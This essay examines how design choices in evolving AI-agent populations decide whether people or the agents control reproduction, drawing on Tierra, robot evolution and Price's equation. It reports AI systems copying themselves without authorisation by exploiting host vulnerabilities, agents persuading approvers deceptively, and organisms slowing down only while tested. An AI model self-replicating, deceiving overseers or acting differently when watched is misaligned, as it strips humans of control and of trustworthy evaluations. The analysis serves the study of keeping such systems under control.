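# Who controls reproduction when AI agents evolve: the design choices that turn artificial selection into natural selection

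## Two ways to run evolution inside a computer

Evolutionary computation is a family of programming methods that improve a design by copying it with small changes, testing the copies and building on those that do well. Engineers have used them since the 1960s, mostly on problems with too many possible solutions to check one by one. More recently, researchers have applied them to artificial intelligence. Lo and Zhao (2026) give three examples in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, a language model rewrites pieces of program code. The Darwin Gödel Machine does the same to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own.

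Evolution is artificial selection when a person's criterion determines which variants leave descendants, as when a breeder picks which dogs to mate. It is natural selection when variants spread because of how well they survive and copy themselves in their surroundings, with nobody choosing. A computer can run either, and an experimenter can unintentionally shift from one towards the other by changing a few settings.

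### What evolution needs

Evolution needs copying, variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Inheritance means that a copy resembles its parent more than it resembles the rest of the population. Reproduction must be unequal because of inherited differences, which affect how many copies each variant leaves. Biologists usually credit Richard Lewontin with the short statement of these conditions, which does not mention cells or DNA.

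A program can easily meet the conditions for evolution. Computers copy files easily, and a deliberately unreliable copying step can supply variation. In Avida, a research platform in which small programs copy themselves, the copy instruction sometimes writes the wrong symbol. The offspring run their altered code and pass the alterations on, and because space is limited, some leave more offspring than others. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* (Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria, 2019) concludes that experiments of this sort are "actual instantiations of evolution" and not simulations of it. They meet the definition because inherited differences among the programs change the make-up of the population.

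Luck alone can produce unequal reproduction, so unequal reproduction isn't enough to show that selection is at work. Bedau and Seymour (1994), in *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution*, built a world of food-seeking agents with a parameter that sets how often an agent ignores its inherited strategy and moves at random. When agents always moved at random, some still found food and had more offspring than others, but their inherited strategies had played no part in their success and drifted over the generations. When agents always followed their inherited strategies, the population became much better at gathering food.

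Not everyone agrees that evolution requires copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* presents simulations in support of the idea that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce. The question makes no practical difference for agents that a laboratory copies by the hundred.

### One round of a genetic algorithm

The standard way to breed things in a computer is the genetic algorithm, which Channon and Damper (1999), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, trace to John Holland's work in the early 1960s. Picture a laboratory that breeds 100 coding agents. Each agent is a fixed language model plus some heritable code, a term that covers whatever a copy receives from its parent and can pass on. In this laboratory it consists of a prompt, a few tools and the program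 text that sets out how the agent plans and checks its work. The experimenter, which is to say the person or team in charge, has written a scheduler, a program that makes the copies and runs the rounds from outside the agents. One round goes like this:

1. The scheduler gives every agent the same programming tasks and records how many it solves. That number is the agent's score. (Evolutionary computing speaks of a "fitness function".)
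2. It sorts the 100 agents by score.
3. It keeps the top 20 as parents.
4. It makes five copies of each parent and has a separate language model alter the heritable code of each copy a little.
5. It deletes the whole previous generation, the 20 parents along with the 80 agents that missed the cut, and starts the next round with the 100 copies.

Older genetic algorithms ran nearly the same loop but did step 4 without a language model. The heritable code was a string of symbols, and the program changed a small share of them at random (mutation) and joined stretches from two parents (crossover).

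Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe the loop at work on small wheeled robots. Three separate populations of 80 robots drove around a looping maze. Each robot's heritable code was a string of bits that set the connection strengths in a tiny neural network, and the score rewarded efficient movement. In fewer than 100 generations, most robots drove without hitting anything. The robots were round and could drive either way, but the best robots in every population ended up leading with the side that held six of their eight distance sensors, although nobody had specified a direction. Robots that led with the other side ran into corners more often, scored worse and were less likely to reproduce.

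So breeding can produce results the breeder didn't expect. Those results still had to score well to be selected, which makes this artificial selection, even though Floreano and Keller offer their robots as an illustration of what natural selection can do. Eleven years earlier, Channon and Damper had remarked that many people in the field claimed to be using natural selection when they were using artificial selection.

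### A population that nobody scores

The second way drops steps 1 to 3 and lets each agent's own activity bring about its copying. In Bedau and Seymour's world, piles of food appear at random places on a grid, and agents gather the food and use it up as they move. An agent reproduces when its store of food passes a threshold, splitting the store with its child, and dies when the store runs out. All selection comes from these two rules. The program never compares agents or scores them, and the population size rises and falls on its own. Bedau and Seymour had to infer how well adapted the agents were by measuring how much food was left ungathered. An experimenter can influence such a population by moving the food, but does not choose which agents reproduce.

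### Score and realised fitness

The word "fitness" is confusing here because people use it for both an agent's score and its realised fitness, which is the number of descendants it leaves, whatever its score.

In the breeding laboratory, the experimenter links score to reproduction with a simple rule. Agents ranked 1 to 20 leave five copies each, and those ranked 21 to 100 leave none. Even this link is fairly loose, because the top agent gets no more copies than the twentieth, and an agent that misses the cut by a single task gets none. But the experimenter chose the rule, and once the scores are in, anyone could work out every agent's realised fitness before any copies are made.

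Suppose instead that the agent ranked 63rd starts three copies of itself during its test, although its score is too low for it to be copied. Or suppose that the highest-scoring agent of the round leaves its files so disordered that the copying step fails, and its realised fitness is zero. In both cases, there is a gap between the number of copies set by the ranking and the number the agent actually leaves. If the cause of that gap is heritable, selection will act on it in later rounds. The subject here is the size of this gap, which determines how much control the ranking has over reproduction.

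It can open without any mischief, as a model of Lo and Zhao's makes clear. Take a lineage, meaning an agent together with its descendants, in an environment that is in one of two states each generation: α with probability p, and β otherwise. Every member of the lineage does either a or b. In state α only the members that did a reproduce, with m offspring each, and in state β only those that did b. If a fraction f of the lineage does a, the lineage multiplies by mf when the state is α and by m(1 − f) when it is β. Its long-run growth rate is therefore

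log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f equals p.

With p = 0.7 and m = 2, an experimenter who scored lineages by how often their members take the successful action would prefer f = 0.9 (right 66 per cent of the time) to f = 0.7 (right 58 per cent of the time). If the same two lineages reproduce on their own, the one at 0.9 shrinks by about 7 per cent a generation in the long run, while the one at 0.7 grows by almost 9 per cent. A lineage that always does a would score highest, but it would die out the first time the environment is in state β.

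Lo and Zhao then consider agents that use a faulty evaluator to choose among their own variants. The agents keep improving by the evaluator's measure, and trying more variants only takes them to the wrong target sooner. Natural selection acts on actual growth, so it can eventually pull the population back, though perhaps slowly. This counts as a correction in the model because growth is the standard of success. But the experimenter in the coding laboratory wants solved programming tasks, so if the population moves towards whatever multiplies best, she has lost control of it.

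This is separate from the more familiar worry that a score measures the wrong thing. A laboratory that rewards agents for passing tests may well breed agents that cheat on them, but the experimenter still controls reproduction and can repair the damage by writing a better score. That repair doesn't work once the score no longer determines which agents reproduce.

### From pigeon breeders to evolvable AI

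Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with what pigeon fanciers and farmers had achieved through selective breeding. He used their results to persuade readers that a similar process could happen without anyone directing it, and he called this process natural selection by analogy with the breeders' selection.

The distinction came back when people began to run evolution on computers. In 1989 the physicist Norman Packard separated "extrinsic" adaptation, which follows a fitness function that somebody has specified, from "intrinsic" adaptation, which happens "automatically" as many evolving subsystems interact. Channon and Damper, who quote him, call the two artificial and natural selection. Two years later the biologist Thomas Ray, who had built a virtual computer full of self-copying programs called Tierra, drew the same contrast in the title of a paper, "Is it alive, or is it GA?"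 (GA is short for genetic algorithm.) In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray argues that in most evolutionary software, the evolving thing is a data structure that the simulator copies if it survives the selection phase. Because such organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions", he concludes that artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection.

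Channon and Damper agreed, and cited a practical case. A team had tried to breed schooling behaviour in artificial fish and failed, apparently because its members could not write a score that captured what schooling is. All of these researchers wanted novelty, and they saw the experimenter's criterion as the obstacle.

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish a breeder setting, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem setting, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Drawing on decades of digital experiments, they argue that selfish replication in the ecosystem setting reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. They do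 not think the breeder setting is safe either. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures.

The title refers to Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who, with Simon Friederich, draws a similar line between domesticated and feral AI and finds the alarm premature. The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller and colleagues see it as moving closer to the ecosystem setting and stress that its exploration also improves the system's own coding abilities. Boudry answers that human designers chose the coding benchmarks, and that success on those benchmarks largely determines which agents reproduce. Both descriptions can be true, because the first is about who writes the changes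 and the second is about who picks the parents. Boudry has the better case on control over reproduction, but a scheme with only two labels doesn't fit well when people pick the parents and the agents write the changes.

### Four questions for the laboratory

Müller and colleagues want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete", in the words of HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Nobody can check a demand like that without taking it apart. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make much the same complaint about the breeder and ecosystem settings, which they find useful but hard to govern by until someone turns them into measurable thresholds. They propose to check five properties of a system:

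- whether it creates new instances of itself autonomously
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass on
- whether anything varies them
- whether some pressure selects among them
- how far the system can reach into browsers, cloud computers and the like

This is a sensible test of whether an evolutionary loop exists, but it is less useful for determining who controls the loop. The coding laboratory has three of the five properties (heritable prompts, a source of variation and selection by a benchmark), yet the experimenter's rules determine every birth and deletion.

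Four narrower questions get at control more directly. In its present state the laboratory would answer them as follows.

1. Who starts the copying? The scheduler does, at the end of each round. The copying trigger, the event or decision that causes a new copy, is a place in the top 20, and an agent can reach it only by scoring well.
2. Does culling, the removal of agents from the population, follow the ranking? Yes. The 80 agents with the lowest scores go before they have left any copies. The 20 parents go too, but only after the scheduler has copied them, so their lineages lose nothing. The laboratory could instead remove agents by age, at random or whenever they crash.
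3. Do the agents compete for finite resources? Only by way of the score. Each agent has a quota, a fixed allotment of computing time that it cannot enlarge by its own actions, and the scheduler alone fills the 100 places in the next round.
4. Can the agents rewrite the code they pass on? No. An agent may write what it likes while it works on a task, but the scheduler throws that away, copies from a clean file that the agent cannot reach, and leaves the alterations to the separate language model.

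## Who starts the copying

In the breeding laboratory, an agent cannot copy itself. The scheduler copies it if it solves enough tasks to finish in the top 20. The experimenter could hand more of this process over to the agents. How much control she gives up depends on whether she can still refuse a particular copy, know how many copies exist, and stop the copying.

### From the scheduler's list to the agent's own code

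When only the scheduler can copy agents, the person running it can easily control reproduction. She can prevent an agent from being copied by leaving it off the list. Every round starts with exactly 100 agents, and she can stop all copying by ending one program.

Suppose she now gives the agents a tool for requesting copies of themselves, and the scheduler approves or declines each request. She can still refuse any copy, she has a log of requests as well as births, and she can stop the process by declining everything. How much control she keeps depends on how the scheduler decides. If it approves only requests from the top 20, the ranking still determines which agents can reproduce, but a high-scoring agent that never asks leaves no descendants. If it grants one request in ten at random, an agent that asks 30 times in a round gets three copies on average, while an agent that asks ten times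 gets one. If persistence is heritable, persistent agents will then take over the population, even though nobody wanted that trait.

Requiring a person's approval has a similar weakness, because it favours agents that write convincing requests. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over humans, which can bring them further capabilities, including the ability to replicate.

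The experimenter can also replace approval with a rule, so that her program copies any agent that reaches a threshold. Bedau and Seymour's program copied an agent whenever it had gathered enough food. The experimenter can still count the copies exactly and switch the rule off, but she can't refuse a single agent without changing the rule or adding a veto. She also no longer sets the number of births, which now equals the number of agents that reach the threshold.

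Whether a rule amounts to artificial selection depends on what the threshold measures. Copying every agent after its thirtieth solved task applies the experimenter's criterion, but copying every agent that has accumulated an hour of computing time will favour any way of accumulating it, including ways that solve no tasks.

Finally, the agents can run their own copying code. In the laboratory, this would mean giving them permission to write files and start new processes, and including in their heritable code a routine that duplicates the rest. The experimenter can then prevent a copy only by withholding something it needs, such as disk space, processor time or login credentials. To stop the copying altogether, she has to shut down every machine that holds a copy, and she can count the copies accurately only if her monitoring detects them all. This is manageable on one sealed computer but could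 be very hard on an open network.

### Tierra, where programs copy themselves

Tierra is a sealed computer of this kind. As Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes it, it is a simulated machine with a small language of 32 instructions and a block of memory, the "soup", that holds about 60,000 of them. He started each run with a single program, the "ancestor", which is 80 instructions long. He had written it to debug the simulator, and it can do nothing except copy itself, in four steps:

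1. It measures itself. Short markers, made of instructions that do nothing when executed, sit at its beginning and end. The program searches for both markers and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It claims memory, by requesting a block of that length from Tierra's operating system.
3. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The part of its code that does this, the copy procedure, has a marker of its own.
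4. It divides. The parent loses the right to write in the new block, the offspring starts running on a virtual processor of its own, and both go on to make more copies.

The first copy takes 839 executed instructions, and each later copy takes 813 because the parent doesn't measure itself again. Step 2 is formally a request, but nobody reviews it.

A part of the operating system called the slicer gives each program in turn a slice of processor time. If every slice is the same size, short programs have an advantage because they need fewer instructions to make a copy. The experimenter can instead scale the slices with program length, so that length makes no difference or long programs have the advantage.

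Another part, the reaper, starts removing programs when they fill about 80 per cent of the memory. It takes them from the front of a queue, which new programs join at the back. A program that makes an error moves forward one place, unless the program ahead of it has made more errors. A program that successfully executes either of two difficult instructions can move back one place. So programs are generally more likely to be removed as they age, and badly flawed ones are removed sooner.

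The system creates variation by flipping bits at random. During copying, it flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, or about one error in every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor. It also flips bits elsewhere in the soup at a lower rate, and it occasionally executes instructions slightly wrongly.

The ancestor and its offspring typically filled the soup with about 375 programs within 400,000 executed instructions. Once the soup was full, most programs initially reproduced only once before the reaper removed them, and new variants slowly began to appear and spread.

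In runs that favoured small size, Ray saw the programs shrink to a limit that differed from run to run. The shortest had 22 instructions and made a copy in 146 processor cycles. The ancestor needed 839, so the descendant was 5.75 times as efficient. A much longer run of 15 billion instructions produced a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, where the ancestor copied one. Human programmers also use this technique, which they call "unrolling the loop". The program had also evolved a way to double its share of processor time.

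Parasites also evolved. One flipped bit can turn the ancestor's copy-procedure marker into an end marker. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, leaving out the copy procedure, so its offspring can't reproduce alone. But Tierra protects a program's memory only against writing, so other programs can read and execute it. When the offspring searches for a copy procedure, the search continues into neighbouring memory. If it finds an intact program within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the offspring acts as a parasite and uses that program's copy procedure to copy itself.

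Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They didn't harm their hosts directly, but they competed with the hosts and had the advantage of being smaller. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches failed, and the resulting errors moved the parasites towards the front of the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle began again.

The programs then evolved defences. Ray found 79-instruction programs that resisted the parasites, and then a 51-instruction parasite that got round the resistance. Other programs captured a parasite's processor when it ran their code and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. These gave way to programs that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and 27-instruction cheats then exploited that cooperation.

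Ray had not designed any of these interactions. He could still shape the population through the slicer, and in one run that favoured large programs, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions. An automated "genebank" recorded new variants and their immediate ancestors, collecting more than 29,000 self-copying variants in several days. Ray could also stop everything by ending the simulation, since Tierra's programs are just data to the real computer. He had chosen a simulated machine partly because he was concerned that evolution in real machine code could produce viruses that were difficult to eradicate.

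Stopping evolution while keeping the programs running was harder. For experiments on how variants compete, Ray set the mutation rate to zero, but this wasn't enough when parasites were present. Parasites copy sloppily and move pieces of code between programs, so a population can keep evolving even when mutation flips no bits. Ray also had to require that offspring be identical to their parents.

### Who makes the copy and what sets it off

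Drawing on Tierra, Ray argues that in any computer model of evolution, whatever carries out the replication determines the fitness function. The simulator does the copying in a genetic algorithm, while programs in Tierra copy themselves. He also quotes a warning from Cariani, whose work on emergence he uses, that devices which evolve their own criteria "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes", because their criteria might diverge from ours.

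Making a copy is a separate job from deciding when to make one, so the warning is sound but the lesson is too strong. A farmer chooses the bull even though the cow grows her calf without his help. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) describes livestock breeding as artificial selection combined with natural reproduction. Ray himself planned something similar for Tierra, where he wanted to insert useful code into the programs and reward them with processor time according to how well it worked. This is close to what Avida does.

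Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, call their agents self-replicating, but the agents contain no copying code. The experimenters' program makes every copy, and it doesn't use a score to decide which agents to copy. Each agent is a small neural network that occupies one cell in a row and plays a game or controls a simulated robot. At every time step, each living agent has the same fixed chance of becoming a parent. If it does, the program puts a mutated copy of it in one of the two neighbouring cells, provided that cell is empty. Agents that stay alive longer therefore tend to leave more copies.

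In the simplest task, an agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart and dies if the pole tips too far. The first 200 agents lasted about 100 time steps on average. Shortly after the 300th agent, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled all 32 cells. Deaths then stopped, and births must have stopped too, because a copy needs an empty cell.

In three Atari games, this rule favored different agents than an experimenter selecting by points would have chosen. In one version of *Boxing*, an agent died as soon as its opponent was ahead on points. Agents that won quickly spread first, but reaching 100 points ended the match and killed the agent, so agents that held back and let the clock run replaced them. In *Space Invaders*, agents shot every alien except one and then dodged its fire, because clearing the screen would have ended the game. In *Pong*, where conceding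 a point was fatal, agents found a spot where the paddle could stay still while the ball went back and forth indefinitely.

Schmidgall and Hays could change the outcome by changing the rule. When *Pong* agents also had to score regularly to stay alive, the agents found a position from which they won points without conceding any. A simulated robot arm that gained energy by touching targets evolved to spin rapidly and sweep across every place a target might be. Once movement used energy, the arm reached for targets slowly and precisely, as the experimenters had expected.

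These experiments are better evidence that such behaviour can evolve than of how often it does. Schmidgall and Hays report the first solution they obtained for each task, so they didn't pick the most striking of many runs, but a second run might end differently. They also say that some environments were difficult to solve or didn't translate well into rules of life and death.

### Robots that spread genomes by meeting

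Schmidgall and Hays used one central program to make all the copies. Bredeche and Montanier (2010) did without one in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*. Their method, mEDEA, runs separately on each robot, and they tested it with 100 simulated robots in an arena with obstacles. A robot's genome sets the connection strengths of the small neural network that steers it. As the robot drives around, it continually broadcasts its genome to any robot nearby and stores the genomes it receives. At the end of a generation, it deletes its own genome, picks a stored one at random, changes it slightly and starts driving with that. A robot that has received no genomes stands still until another robot comes past.

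Selection happens even though no robot compares genomes. A genome that leaves its robot stuck in a corner does not spread, while one that steers its robot towards others gets into more robots' memories and so has more chances of being drawn at random.

For the first 75 generations, the robots only had to meet each other. Then Bredeche and Montanier made them collect energy from food items in the arena as well. The number of active robots dropped and then recovered, although the population died out in 3 of 100 runs. Robots that ran out of energy got a refill from outside, so the recovery didn't depend entirely on evolved behaviour.

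To check whether the genomes had become better at spreading, the experimenters picked ten from different generations, put each into ten robots, turned mutation off and let them compete for 100 generations. Across more than 1,000 such contests, genomes from later generations tended to win. However, the robots carrying them weren't especially good at collecting food, which would be a problem if that were their job. On average, the robots gathered about as much energy as they used, and Bredeche and Montanier suggest that gathering more would have left them less time to meet other robots.

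In a follow-up experiment that supports the same point, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues added a "sun" that the robots could sense but that gave them nothing (*Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*). Every 50 generations it moved to the other side of the arena. The robots ended up gathering near it in 59 per cent of the runs examined by hand, and in 85 per cent of those with populations of 50 or more. Because all the robots could sense the sun, it made a good meeting place, and a genome that led its robot there had many others to spread to. The paper also reports an implementation on 20 physical robots.

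In mEDEA, the experimenter has no central list of births and no point where she could refuse one. She would have to collect records from every robot to get a full count, and reach every robot to stop the process. But the number of active genomes can't exceed 100, because genomes spread between existing robots and no robot can build another.

Eiben and colleagues consider what happens when this limit is also removed. Their paper reports no experiments but sets out a programme for evolving physical things, such as robots or engineered bacteria, whose birth and death are real. They envisage reproduction without a central loop, controlled by individuals that "decide" when and with whom to mate. They acknowledge that this makes populations harder to control. Setting the population size is trivial in a genetic algorithm, but it can be difficult to keep evolving robots or bacteria from dying out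 or multiplying without limit.

They therefore want a kill switch that evolution can't circumvent, and a "freeze switch" that stops further evolution while leaving the population alive. Ray's trouble with the parasites suggests that the freeze switch may be harder to build than it sounds. Isolating the population would reduce the risk, but it would rule out uses such as medical robots inside the body or organisms that eat waste. Eiben and colleagues note that physical evolution doesn't strictly require decentralised reproduction, so a designer could send every birth through a single reproduction centre and keep the count there.

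### Copying without evolution

According to Müller and colleagues, evaluations from 2025 and 2026 report that AI systems built on language models have copied themselves without explicit prompting and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting vulnerabilities in host computers. They add that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but that it allows for a transition to the ecosystem setting. The ability to copy themselves may not mean that the systems will now evolve.

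Suppose all 100 agents in the laboratory gain the ability to copy themselves, and each makes two exact copies per round before the scheduler deletes the original. The population doubles each round, and the experimenter soon runs short of disk space. But the mix of agents stays the same, so the population hasn't evolved. Ray notes that computer worms and viruses can also replicate but are unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. He designed Tierra's language to tolerate such changes. AI agents may be less protected from evolving than worms are, since a reworded prompt usually still works.

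Variation alone doesn't produce selection either. If the copies differ only in how they indent their code, and indentation doesn't affect copying, the proportions of the different styles will drift at random. The same can happen in mEDEA. Bredeche and colleagues point out that if every robot received every other robot's genome, all genomes would have an equal chance of survival. The robots would still copy and mutate genomes, but without selection.

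Selection begins when an inherited difference affects how many copies an agent leaves. Suppose one of the 100 agents has an extra line in its prompt that leads it to make 10 per cent more copies than the others, and its descendants inherit the line. Its lineage grows from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 48 rounds.

This calculation does not depend on how many programming tasks the agents solve. It would if the experimenter removed low-scoring agents, and any copies they had made, before those copies could reproduce.

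## Whether removal follows a ranking

A lineage that makes 10 per cent more copies than the others can't take over if the experimenter deletes enough of its members each round. Whether she does depends on how she chooses which agents to delete, and at present she ranks them by score. If she chose by age, at random or by a fixed pass mark instead, she would have less control over which traits spread.

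### How a ranking moves the average

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a short equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. The trait, z, can be anything with a numerical value, such as the length of an agent's prompt. Each agent also has a relative fitness, w, which is the number of copies it leaves divided by the population's average. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives the equation as

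change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Cov(w, z), the selection term, is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent and the average of its copies. E(w Δz), the transmission term, averages these differences over all agents, giving more weight to those that leave more copies. So if agents with long prompts leave more copies, prompts will get longer, unless something in the copying tends to shorten them.

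The equation follows from the definitions alone. The average among the copies is E(w(z + Δz)), and because w averages 1, subtracting the parents' average leaves these two terms. Some critics therefore find the equation empty. One group compared it to the footballers' joke that they will win the next match by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know that. The equation gives a general definition of selection, though it can't predict what a population will do.

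It is useful for the laboratory because w counts the copies an agent leaves, however they came about. If the ranking alone determines w, selection can spread a trait only if it correlates with high scores. This includes traits nobody asked for. For example, if agents that write long comments happen to solve more tasks, comments will get longer.

Suppose the laboratory's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The top 20 per cent of a bell curve average about 1.4 standard deviations above the middle, a figure that breeders call the selection intensity. The 20 parents therefore average 64. Each has a relative fitness of 5 and every other agent has 0, so the covariance between fitness and score is 64 − 50 = 14 points. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* notes that biologists also call this covariance the selection differential,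 S.

The copies won't average 64, because some of the parents were lucky. An agent that attempts the same task twice may solve it only once. Suppose half of the variance in scores comes from differences in heritable code and the other half from luck. This heritable share is the heritability, h², and breeders use it to predict the response to selection, R:

R = h²S

This is the breeder's equation, which here gives 0.5 × 14 = 7, so the next round should average 57. Price's equation gives the same increase, with a selection term of 14 and a transmission term of −7, because the copies average 7 points less than their parents.

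The calculation assumes that alterations to the copies don't change the average score. If they lower it by 2 points, the gain falls from 7 points to 5. The calculation also covers only one round. The parents are more alike than the members of the population they came from, so if the alterations added no new variation, the gain in the next round would drop from 7 points to a little under 5.

The transmission term can even outweigh the ranking. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) applies Price's equation to AI systems that design their own successors. People control fitness by allocating computing resources, but the programs determine what their successors are like. If every successor were an exact copy, average fitness could never fall, because its change would equal the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. Without exact copying, average fitness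 can fall. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program designs a single successor less fit than itself, and fitness can sink towards zero while people keep full control of the computers.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which produces only identical copies of itself. The laboratory could do something similar by setting aside one copy of each parent and never altering it or its descendants. At present the laboratory deletes all 20 parents and alters every copy, so it can permanently lose a good agent if all five of that agent's copies turn out worse.

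### Removal without a ranking

Suppose the scheduler deletes 80 agents at random and makes five copies of each of the other 20. Scores no longer affect who reproduces, but in any round some traits will still spread because their carriers were lucky. Gardner separates this luck from selection by using each agent's expected number of offspring. Because that number is now the same for every agent, the selection term is zero and traits drift.

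Drift can change a population greatly. With the numbers above, chance moves the heritable part of the average score by about 1.4 points in a typical round, up as often as down. After about 50 rounds, the whole population will probably descend from one of the original 100 agents, and that agent need not have had any advantage over the others.

Removal by age can eliminate even chance differences in how many copies agents leave. If the scheduler copies every agent once and then deletes it, each lineage keeps exactly one place, and the population changes only through alterations to the copies. Most random changes to a working program make it worse, so scores would probably decline. The experimenter is no longer selecting agents, but the agents don't control their reproduction either, because nothing they do affects how many copies they leave.

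That changes if the agents can copy themselves. Suppose that after each round of copying, the scheduler deletes the originals, then deletes copies at random until 100 remain. On average, the random deletions remove the same fraction of every lineage, so a lineage that copies itself faster than the rest keeps its advantage. Such a lineage may well die out by chance while it has only a few members, but if it survives that stage, it will tend to take over, whatever its members score. Tierra's reaper, which removed programs mainly by age, likewise didn't stop the fastest copiers from spreading.

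Dropping the ranking gives agents control over reproduction only if something else lets them affect how many copies they leave. Self-copying is the most direct way, but a scheduler that grants copies to persistent agents would have the same effect.

A ranking can also restrain agents that copy themselves. Suppose each of 100 agents makes three copies and shuts down, and the scheduler tests all 300 copies and keeps the best 100. If the members of one lineage scored 5 points below the average, about 18 per cent of their copies would survive, compared with 33 per cent for the population as a whole. The lineage could still hold its share by copying more, but each member would have to make almost six copies.

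This works only if the scheduler tests every copy before it can reproduce. A copy that has moved to another machine has no rank. The test also has to reflect how the agents behave the rest of the time. In one well-known case, digital organisms evolved to slow their copying only while the experimenter was testing them.

### Tournaments and archives

An experimenter can use scores without sorting the whole population. In a tournament, the scheduler draws a few agents at random and copies the one with the highest score. With 100 tournaments of four agents each, the top agent gets about four copies on average, the agent ranked 50th gets about half a copy and the bottom agent almost never gets one. The winners score about one standard deviation above the average, so the gain in the first round is about 5 points, compared with 7 when selecting the top 20. Luck also matters more, because in about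 2 per cent of rounds the top agent isn't drawn for any tournament and leaves no copies.

Miconi and Channon's *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* holds contests between randomly chosen individuals and removes any individual that has lost a set number of times. It never ranks the whole population, but it still removes weak competitors sooner, and the experimenter still decides what counts as losing.

A scheduler that keeps an archive removes nothing. It stores every agent it has made and draws parents from the store, favouring those with high scores, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines an individual's fitness as births minus deaths plus one, so an individual that survives counts towards its own fitness. If the laboratory keeps all its agents and adds five copies of each of the top 20, those 20 have a fitness of 6 and the other 80 have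 a fitness of 1. Under the original rules, the figures were 5 and 0.

The average score in the archive therefore rises by only 3.5 points, because 100 copies averaging 57 join 100 old agents averaging 50. This matters little if the scheduler keeps choosing parents from the top of the ranking. The experimenter no longer removes agents, but their scores still determine which are likely to be copied. An agent that had a mediocre score in round 3 can still become a parent in round 30. However, she has to store the old agents as inactive files. If they all kept running and could copy themselves, nothing in the archive would hold back those that copied fastest.

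### A pass mark

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution through the Artificial Life World*, argue against judging individuals relative to each other. They want open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms indefinitely. Nobody knows which forms will lead to interesting ones later, so a ranking may remove the ancestors of something valuable. They propose a minimal criterion, a task that an individual must complete before it can reproduce. The task must be hard enough to keep the population from degenerating, but an individual gains nothing by completing it better than others.

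Chromaria is a simulated world built to test this and other conditions. Its creatures are coloured shapes, each steered by a neural network. To reproduce, a creature has to travel to a spot whose colours match its own body closely enough and plant itself there. It then joins a queue of up to 100 parents. The program copies each parent in turn to produce offspring, and drops the oldest parent when the queue is full.

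Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied how close the match had to be. They ran 50 experiments of 350,000 reproductions each and sorted the creatures' colourings into 216 possible types. When the program required a 95 per cent match, an average run produced 51 types. At 87.5 per cent it produced about 178, and at 75 per cent all 216 appeared. The share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled during these runs.

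In ten of the 50 experiments, every creature had offspring whatever it did. Planting died out in all ten, although the program would have accepted any attempt, and many creatures ended up crashing into walls. Price's equation explains this decline. Because every creature reproduced, there was little or no selection to oppose random changes to the neural networks, which break a behaviour more easily than they build one. The creatures also had no way to copy themselves, so the population decayed without coming under anyone's control.

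A pass mark selects because lineages whose members pass more reliably leave more descendants, but this selection weakens as the population improves. Suppose the coding laboratory sets a mark of 50 and divides the 100 places equally among the agents that reach it. In the first round, half of them pass and the average score rises by about 4 points. If the spread and heritability stay the same, about 98 per cent will pass by the time the average reaches 70, and the gain will be below a third of a point per round. If the alterations lower the average by one point per round, it will stop rising at about 63.

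The experimenter can therefore use a pass mark to enforce a minimum, but she has little control over anything above it. If the agents can also copy themselves, the fastest copiers among those that pass will spread. She might accept that if the pass mark covered everything she cared about, but she would have to know what to include before the first round.

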